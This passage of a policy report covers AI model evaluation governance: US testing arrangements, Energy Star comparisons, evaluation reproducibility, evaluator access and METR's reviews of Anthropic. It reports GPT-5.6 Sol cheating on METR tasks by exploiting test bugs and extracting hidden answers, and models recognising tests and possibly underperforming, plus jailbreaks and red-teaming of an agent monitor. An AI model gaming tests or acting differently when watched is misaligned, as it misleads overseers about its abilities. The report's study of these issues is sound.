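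Loesel (2026) reports in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that CAISI's voluntary pre-release testing began in 2024 and that more developers joined in May 2026. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

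Government testers also use outside help. In October the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks that it developed through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). ("CAISSI" is CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

The UK's AISI still publishes detailed results, including from a recent test of whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated corporate network. CAISI, by contrast, has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The British work shows that a public body can test frontier models regularly and publish the results. It is weaker evidence about compulsory vetting, because AISI depends on developers' cooperation for early access and doesn't decide whether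 they may release a model.

### Voluntary testing or a licence?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. According to Sexton, this followed a call from another company that had found a jailbreak, and the officials who took the call had not been involved in earlier safety evaluations. The administration later lifted the controls without explaining what had made the models safe. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

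Conner (2026), writing in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner had argued at more length in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that no single step amounted to licensing, but that other developers would find it hard to refuse a government request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published in June by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with very different politics, reached the same conclusion.

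The two cases show that the government can delay a frontier release without a licensing law. Developers therefore face one of the main drawbacks of licensing without getting published criteria or a clear right of appeal. But two cases don't prove that every developer now needs permission, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate.

The administration finished its framework for the voluntary scheme in August but has not published it. Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would be a serious problem for AISI, which tests American models before release.

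Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. On 30 October the government told the group that all 30 relevant records were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they include the seven-page framework itself.

### Energy Star's government tests

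Energy Star has also combined government and private testing. In 2010, while the EPA was preparing to hand certification to private bodies, the Energy Department started a pilot programme to test labelled appliances itself. Karney, the official in charge, gave two reasons for the pilot in a presentation, *ENERGY STAR Testing* (2010). GAO had just shown how easy it was to get the label, and the government was putting $300 million into rebates for people who bought labelled appliances.

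The department chose seven product types, including refrigerators, clothes washers and room air conditioners. It aimed to test a random 20% of the basic models of each type. It bought the appliances and hired laboratories with no ties to manufacturers to test them. A laboratory first tested one unit of each model, and the department took no further action if the result was within 5% of the Energy Star specification. Otherwise, the department could test up to seven more units before deciding whether the model complied.

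| Pilot results | Interim, September 2010 | Final, February 2012 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models given a first test | 139 of a planned 266 | 239 |
| Models needing further action | 24 (17%) | 44 (18%) |
| Met the specification after more tests | Not yet known | 12 |
| Referred to the EPA | Not yet known | 24 |
| Other outcomes | Not yet known | 8 |

At the halfway point, Karney projected that 47 models would need further action, close to the final count of 44. The summary of the final report (Department of Energy, 2012) gives 24 referrals, or 10% of the models tested, but the report's tables for each product add up to only 19, or 8%.

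Both figures are worse than the 2% failure rate that the EPA's inspector general found among electronics in 2009, so self-certification may have worked less well for appliances. They are also worse than the 2023 figure of about 3%, which comes from 29 models disqualified by the EPA and 1,086 tests of products other than lighting. This is some evidence that compliance improved after the reform, although the 2023 figure covers many products besides appliances.

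The department also learned from the pilot to delay telling manufacturers about failed tests. At first it told them as soon as a model failed the first test, and they often stopped making the model before the department could buy more units. It then decided to wait until it had tested at least four units, much as certifiers do today. An AI developer that learned of a bad result early could likewise change the model before the evaluator had finished. The change might make users safer, but nobody could then confirm what the original model had been able to do.

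From spring 2011, the EPA's private certifiers retested products while the Department of Energy ran its own tests on some of the products it regulated. The department reported failures to the EPA, which controlled the label. It later cut back its testing where it was satisfied with private checks. Under agreements from 2013 and 2015, it said it would not retest models in the appliance manufacturers' own verification programme as long as their association met certain conditions.

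A similar mixture could work for AI. Private evaluators would do most of the testing, and a public body would repeat a random sample of their work. If the public tests kept finding dangers that one evaluator had missed, the government would have good evidence against that evaluator. The pilot also shows that government can control testing without owning the laboratories, because the Energy Department, rather than the manufacturers, chose the products and hired the testers.

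### Could CAISI do the work?

CAISI is small for the size of its job. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million, considers that too little for systematic assessments, and proposes at least $100 million a year. ABC News reports that CAISI has no permanent leader. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

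As a rough illustration, suppose five developers each release four major models a year. If CAISI spent its whole budget on evaluating them, a budget of $15 million would provide $750,000 per model, and $100 million would provide $5 million. Based on cost estimates by Brundage and colleagues, $750,000 would pay for a few weeks or months of limited testing, while $5 million could pay for a much deeper audit. CAISI has other work, so the real amounts would be lower.

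Khan expects skilled staff to be a bigger constraint than ordinary computing power, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one. Most people with the right experience work for the developers, which pay more than government. If CAISI hired them, it would need rules to keep them from judging their former employers, and waiting periods before they could return to industry.

Another worry is that government testing could be too slow. Developers release models every few months, while Sexton notes that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. A strict deadline would limit delays, but CAISI might miss it. OpenAI's blueprint would then let the developer go ahead, which Khan criticises because the check would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. This seems a sensible compromise, since the developer would know the longest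 possible wait and CAISI would have a chance to finish.

### Politics and secrecy

The hardest objection to answer is that a president could use safety tests to reward friends and punish critics. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told O'Brien that giving the NSA's director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic. CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

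Sexton acknowledges this danger but argues that the government already has a veto in practice, as the Fable case showed. A law could at least make the government's decisions more predictable, and Sexton wants any block on a model to be temporary and reversible where possible. The Center for American Progress would add compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule the decision. Private evaluators would not remove politics either, because under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce would still decide whether to suspend a model.

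These are good arguments for replacing the present system with a law, but they don't show that government should do all the testing. A private evaluator's report could make it harder for officials to invent a danger or hide one. If CAISI does the tests, Congress could get some of the same protection by requiring the agency to publish its findings before anyone else in government decides how to respond.

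Some secrecy is unavoidable, because developers who saw the test questions could train their models to do well on them, and some results would help attackers if published. But the government can keep those details secret and still publish the rules on which models it tests, how long testing may take and who makes the decision. On 9 September a coalition of 28 groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen, asked Trump to do roughly that. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups accepted that there could be good reasons to withhold parts of the framework.

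The coalition also thought sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration had largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the framework. A small developer can't prepare for a test if it doesn't know whether the test will apply to its model.

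## Are AI evaluations repeatable enough to accredit?

Accreditation assumes that two competent laboratories testing the same item will get about the same result. Simple question-and-answer tests of AI models can come close to that. In the tests that matter most for frontier AI, a model works for hours with tools or an expert attacks its safeguards. Most of these tests are not yet that repeatable, because the score depends heavily on the tester's choices. This is true whether the tester is a licensed firm, an unlicensed auditor or a government institute.

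### What an assessor would ask

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory that invents or modifies a test method has to validate it, which means providing evidence that the method measures what the client needs to know. A laboratory that uses an established standard method only has to show that it can perform the method properly. Most tests of dangerous capabilities would need validation, because few established methods exist.

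The assessor would also ask how uncertain the result is. The laboratory has to consider everything that could significantly affect the result, including its equipment, its procedure and random variation. Its records must let someone repeat the test under conditions as close as possible to the original. It should also compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can, usually through proficiency testing.

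A refrigerator laboratory can meet these demands fairly easily. The test method fixes the room temperature, the appliance's settings and its contents, and a calibrated meter measures the electricity. Two laboratories may still get slightly different results. AI evaluation requires a further step called elicitation, in which evaluators rewrite instructions, add tools and allow more computing to find out what a model can do. A capability score therefore depends on the harness, the computing budget and the marking method as well as the model.

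### The harness and the budget

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends choosing a harness to suit the claim the evaluator wants to make. To find out what a model can do at its best, the evaluator should use the strongest harness, tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have. To compare two models, the evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use a shared harness or a small set chosen in advance. To test safeguards, the evaluator should build the strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker in question. In each case, OpenAI wants the report to describe the harness and budget so that readers can see what produced the score.

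A fixed harness makes an AI evaluation easy to repeat, but it can hide what a model is able to do, which would be a problem for accreditation bodies. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on OpenAI's long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important details as a session grows. A laboratory that left this feature out could get the same misleadingly low score every time. If each laboratory instead builds the best harness it can, careful laboratories may still get different scores.

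OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own coding tool. This is reasonable because many people will use the models there, but it means the developer supplies part of the test equipment. An assessor would want the laboratory to check that equipment itself.

Budgets matter just as much. Evaluators usually count them in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose by a similar amount each time the computing budget grew by the same factor, and the researchers saw no plateau. OpenAI's playbook reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved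 results on UK AISI's cyber range by up to 59%.

A model that is able to complete a task can still fail it if its token budget is too small. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, one of its simulated attacks, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The Decoder reports that in the institute's tests, success rates on software engineering tasks also rose by about 25% when the budget increased from one million tokens to ten million.

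But a larger token budget doesn't always help. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes how the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models on hacking puzzles, 40 from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from Intercode. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Changing the instructions or removing one of the tools also had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis.

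One setting did matter, for one of the models. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and when the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%. Model F was much less sensitive, perhaps because other settings already limited its randomness. (The summary in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* has the two models the other way round, which is a good argument for keeping the original logs.)

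In these results, the size of the effect depends on the model and the task, so an evaluator can't apply a simple correction for a small budget or an unsuitable setting. The evaluator has to run the test at several budgets and report whether the score was still rising at the largest. If it was, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Marking the answers

The most extreme example of scoring affecting a result comes from METR (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden shortcuts. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

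| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

All three estimates come from the same attempts by the same model. METR normally treats cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A standard could require every laboratory to count cheating as failure, but two laboratories would still agree only if they caught the same cheating, which is harder when the cheating is more ingenious.

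Evaluators often use another AI model to mark answers, because people are slow and expensive. In the part of the joint exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two AI judges assessed how safely other models had behaved. UK AISI reports that the judges disagreed with human markers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient than the humans for most languages.

An AI judge may also favour models from its own developer. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) estimated that GPT-5.5 received favourable marks about 11 percentage points more often when the judge came from the same developer, after adjusting for each judge's general leniency. A second analysis gave a similar estimate, but its confidence interval included zero, so the bias may not be real. A cautious laboratory would use a judge from another company.

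An evaluator can calibrate an AI judge much as a laboratory calibrates a thermometer against a reference before relying on it. People mark a representative sample of the answers, and the evaluator checks how often the judge agrees with them. The evaluator would need to do this again whenever the judge, the marking instructions or the kind of task changed.

### Missing records

Few published results contain enough information for anyone to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 reported results from 30 organisations, grouped by model, benchmark and measure. Of these groups, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting and 93.9% lacked the temperature. Every group for tests of AI agents lacked the plan and limits of the evaluation.

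For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported on, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. The study covered only published reports, and some organisations may keep much better records privately. An assessor would ask to see those records, which is one advantage of accreditation over reading what laboratories publish.

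It is fairly clear what those files should contain. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national AI institutes, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for third-party evaluators. The guide tells them to keep full logs of the model's answers and the AI judge's marks, and to record the exact model version, the company that hosted it, the test code version and all the settings. The host matters because companies can run the same model in ways that change its performance.

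The guide also warns evaluators not to refine their instructions on the same questions used for the final score, because the score may then measure how well they fitted the harness to those questions. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for refinement and keeping the rest unseen until the final run. An assessor could check from the logs that the two sets were kept separate, without expertise in hacking or biology.

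### When institutes test the same model

The closest AI has come to proficiency testing was a pilot in the autumn of 2024 by the institutes' network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *A Pilot Testing Exercise* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. One test used school mathematics problems, and another checked whether the model could answer questions about a passage and recognise when the passage did not contain the answer.

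| Institute | Mathematics (% correct) | Reading (F1 score, out of 100) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

In mathematics, the first results differed by as much as 6.5 points, although all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams shared their code and logs and found that the gap came from differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they had set on the length of its reasoning. After they fixed these differences, the results were much closer.

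The stated margins of about half a point did not account for these errors. They evidently covered random variation but not differences in method, so an ISO/IEC 17025 assessor would probably reject them as incomplete. Even after the correction, the British and American results differed by more than expected from their margins.

The gap in reading scores came from deliberate choices, so debugging could not remove it. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving detailed instructions, while the other teams gave it basic ones. The American score is probably the best guide to what the model can achieve, though the others may be closer to what an ordinary user would get.

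The network learned more about methods from its later exercises, but less about whether laboratories agree. In the second, Singapore ran all the tests in ten languages on its own platform (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). In the hacking part of the third, three institutes started from a shared set-up and each changed different settings. That is a good way to learn which settings matter, but a proficiency test requires every laboratory to run the same test separately. Adan and colleagues had found no fourth exercise by the time they published their paper in November 2026. They also found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three, although both contributed translations and analysis.

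Ordinary published results allow a rougher comparison. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which different organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold did not account for random variation, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Random variation is the easiest part of the problem to solve, because a laboratory can repeat the test. In the joint hacking tests, Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, under identical settings. But Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Repeating a test does not fix a badly chosen harness or a mistake in the task. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused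 four of one model's ten attempts to fail.

### Scoring five evaluators

Proficiency testing turns differences between laboratories into a standard score:

$$z = \frac{x - X}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is a laboratory's result, $X$ is the assigned value (the organiser's best estimate of the right answer), and $\sigma$ is the accepted spread of results between competent laboratories. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning. A laboratory that scores beyond 3 in either direction must find out what went wrong.

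In an invented example, five evaluators test one model on the same hacking tasks. The organiser sets $\sigma$ at 5 percentage points in advance and uses the average of the five results, 47%, as $X$. Evaluator E gets 63%, so its score is (63 − 47) / 5 = 3.2.

| Evaluator | Tasks solved | $z$ if $X$ = 47% | $z$ if $X$ = 58% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 40% | −1.4 | −3.6 |
| B | 42% | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| C | 44% | −0.6 | −2.8 |
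| D | 46% | −0.2 | −2.4 |
| E | 63% | +3.2 | +1.0 |

Five results are too few to estimate $X$ precisely, so E may not have failed, although it appears to be the only one that did. The standard deviation of the results is 9.2 points, so the standard error of their average is 9.2 / √5, or about 4.1. With so few results, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, from about 36% to 58%. If $X$ is 58%, as in the last column, E did well and the other four did not.

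Calculating $\sigma$ from the results instead of choosing it in advance would make matters worse, because E's unusual result also increases the spread. E's score would fall to 16 / 9.2, or 1.7, and it would pass. With five laboratories, no result can be more than 4 / √5, or about 1.8, standard deviations from the group's average, so no laboratory could fail, however bad its work was.

A common guideline is that the standard error of $X$ should be no more than $0.3\sigma$, or 1.5 points here. If competent evaluators' results vary by about 5 points, meeting the guideline would take 12 of them. It would be hard to find 12 organisations that can run a demanding frontier test, let alone persuade them all to test the same model in the same month.

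Even 12 evaluators might agree on the wrong answer. If E got a higher score because it built a better harness, then only E found out what the model could do, yet the scheme would require E to investigate its score as a mistake. Refrigerator laboratories don't have this problem, because a reading far above everyone else's is more likely to come from a fault than from better testing.

Organisers of proficiency tests for chemistry laboratories can send out samples of known content, so that the reference value $X$ doesn't depend on what the participants report. An AI organiser could similarly train a model to hide a particular ability, or leave a known hole in a filter, and see which evaluators find it. Five participants would then be enough to learn something about each one. The main difficulty would be making the planted weakness resemble a natural one.

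### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell that they are being tested and may act differently as a result. Appliances can do this too. In 2010, some LG refrigerators sold in Australia turned out to have a device that detected test-room conditions and switched to an energy-saving mode. Somebody had to design that device, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

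Recognising a test does not always change a model's results. In an experiment described in OpenAI's playbook, Apollo Research indicated to GPT-5.5 that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison samples. Apollo could see this only because it had access to the reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

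Agreement between laboratories doesn't show that their results are right, because a model that recognises every laboratory's tests could behave well in all of them and differently elsewhere. Capability tests are less vulnerable to this than tests of behaviour, since recognising a test doesn't help a model solve problems beyond its ability, though it could still underperform on purpose.

### Could accreditation start small?

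Supporters of accreditation can reply that an accreditation body could begin with the few methods that are stable and add others later. NIST's testing programme, AITE, does not accredit anyone, but it is growing in this way. According to Executive Gov, it will accept only a very limited number of additional tests and models in its first phase, while it works out how to collaborate with outside partners.

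The pilot suggests that question-and-answer tests could be accredited first. Three institutes got close agreement on mathematics problems once they had compared their code, and a written method could have settled those details beforehand. However, the institutes acknowledged that the mathematics test was probably too easy to distinguish between good models. The network's 2026 guide also covers mainly question-and-answer tests. It leaves out tests of safeguards and of how models tend to behave, and refers readers elsewhere for most of the difficulties with testing agents. The methods ready for accreditation are therefore mostly the least useful for assessing catastrophic risk.

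A harder test can also be stable for a while. UK AISI has used a fixed set of hacking tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which is meant to keep results comparable, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. By spring 2026, the newest models were succeeding almost every time on the longest tasks, which would take a person 12 hours, and UK AISI concluded that they were at the limit of what the tasks could measure. Laboratories could agree on the score while the test was still hard enough, but how long a pass mark based on it could last is a separate problem.

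A fixed test is also more useful for showing that a model is dangerous than for showing that it is safe. If a model breaks into a network with a basic harness and a small budget, it can certainly do so with a better harness and a larger budget, provided that it did not cheat or already know the answer. If it fails, a more skilful evaluator might still get it to succeed. An accredited laboratory could therefore reliably report success as evidence of danger, but a certifier should not treat failure as evidence of safety.

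The other suggestion is to accredit evaluators for the quality of their process. An assessor would check that the evaluator repeats its tests, keeps complete records, reserves unseen questions, calibrates its AI judges and reads the logs for cheating. These practices remain useful when the test changes. They would also have a good chance of catching the kinds of error found so far, such as the different length limits in the pilot and the wrong file name in the hacking puzzle.

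Fathom objects to audits that only check a developer's paperwork. The same objection applies to evaluators, since a laboratory could keep perfect records of a weak attack. According to Brown, auditors have also not settled how many answers they need to sample when a system's output varies between runs. A checklist that required "enough" repetitions would leave that number undefined.

Process checks would still be worth having, as long as the accreditation body states what each accreditation covers. An evaluator might receive full accreditation for a fixed hacking test and process-only accreditation for open-ended attacks on safeguards. To earn the process-only accreditation, it should also have to find weaknesses that the accreditation body has planted in models.

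## Can evaluators see enough without leaking secrets?

Energy Star's certifiers can buy a refrigerator in a shop, so the manufacturer doesn't choose which unit they test. An AI evaluator can open a customer account, but that gives access only to the public version of a model. Many evaluations call for things the developer controls: a version without safeguards, an unreleased model, a model's written reasoning or the company's internal records.

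Internal records can matter as much to evaluators as access to the model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had been off for eleven months in conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outside laboratory could have attacked the filters on the public service throughout that time without discovering the gap.

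### Access levels and the EU Code

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels (ALs), each of which includes everything in the one before it. These levels describe what an evaluator receives, whereas the AI Assurance Levels discussed earlier describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

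| | AL1, "black-box" | AL2, "grey-box" | AL3, "white-box" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers, written reasoning, versions without safety training, filters on or off | Further training on the evaluator's own data; probabilities behind each answer | Full view of the model's internal workings; custom training methods |
| Information | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), topics in the training data, how the filters work | Detailed account of the developer's own tests | Full internal test reports, make-up of the training data, filter thresholds |
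| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or low-risk model | A large jump in capability | A release decision that depends on the results |

The probabilities in AL2 show why deeper access helps. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read its answers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. With AL2, the evaluator can see how likely the model was to choose each token, and can calculate the probability of the whole answer directly:

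$$\log P(\text{answer}) = \sum_i \log P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{question and earlier tokens})$$

This gives the probability of one exact wording, but a model could express the same dangerous advice in many ways. Sharing these probabilities is also a security risk because, as Charnock and colleagues note, outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and design.

The proposal responds to a gap in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the Code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, but the Code does not explain what access each involves. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, but acknowledge that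 the Code leaves room for disagreement.

The Code is more specific about time, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had less. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A year later, METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR could see the model's reasoning, but it based its preliminary assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

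Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2 safely. Their case for AL3 is more speculative, because the evidence that it reveals more problems comes from open models, and they found no outside evaluator that had used it on a closed model.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

Developers have real security concerns about third-party access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out these concerns in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of frontier developers. Workshop participants and other specialists then reviewed drafts. Google, one of the companies whose secrets are at stake, supported the project.

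The resulting Access–Risk Matrix rates how far each type of access could contribute to each type of harm. "High" means that the access is a main route to the harm, "medium" that it helps in a meaningful way, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited. Here is part of the matrix:

| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the work |
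|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question the model | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Read its internal workings | High | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Change its internal workings | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| See evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Even black-box access carries some risk, since someone who can question a model at length may find a way past its safeguards. The rating for evaluation results also matters for accreditation, because a report that explains how a testing laboratory got past a biological filter could help an attacker do the same. The evaluator therefore has to protect its own findings as well as the developer's secrets.

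Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative. The matrix does not estimate how likely a leak is, and most of the incidents they cite did not involve evaluators. The closest example is from February 2023, when Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. An evaluator who uses a model on the developer's servers never holds a copy, so this kind of leak would be much harder to repeat.

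Evaluators are still targets for attackers. METR's *Updates* page describes two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and later they systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

To reduce the risks, Hurel and colleagues recommend measures such as staff screening, logs of each session and accounts that expire automatically. They assign all the technical measures to developers alone, and most of the procedures and all the contract terms to developers and evaluators jointly. An accreditation body could therefore check only part of the arrangement. A developer might build a secure system so restrictive that even an excellent laboratory could learn little from it. To prevent this, the scheme would also need to require developers to provide a minimum level of access.

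Those rules should list specific items, because the level names do not yet have fixed meanings. Hurel and colleagues borrow the three levels from Charnock and colleagues but put system prompts and a model's raw reasoning in AL2 instead of AL1. An evaluator promised "AL1 access" could find that the developer was using a different definition.

### Two METR reviews of Anthropic

METR published assessments of Anthropic in October and November 2026. In the first, which covered a document, it said almost everything it wanted to say. It had far more access for the second but could publish much less of the evidence.

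Anthropic's August risk report raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models (those pursuing aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Three METR staff members, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

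Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Readers can therefore follow METR's reasoning and compare it with the public version of Anthropic's report. But they cannot see some examples, omitted from that version, that made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also cannot tell from the review whether Anthropic's facts are right, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from the company's internal report and didn't check it against other records.

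In November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

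METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is plausible, and people who want AI development to slow down might agree with it, but Anthropic was still deciding how much the public could see of an assessment of itself.

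Readers can still examine some of METR's analysis, including how much the result depends on the method. Its main benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The redacted evidence is a bigger problem because, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its accuracy, and another expert might have reached a different conclusion. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

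METR's access also revealed uncertainty that the public report had obscured. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x.

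A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Only someone who had read the private report could have told the public how close Anthropic's estimate was to two.

Both assessments require readers to rely on METR, and not everyone does. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. An accreditation body could examine the social ties and the shared building, but only a law or a binding contract could stop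 a developer from withdrawing access.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also learn a lot from talking to a developer's employees. A dispute at OpenAI shows what can go wrong when the company and its staff disagree about how those conversations should work.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

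The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. The company's work with METR continued to produce critical findings. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. The two testers found several new vulnerabilities.

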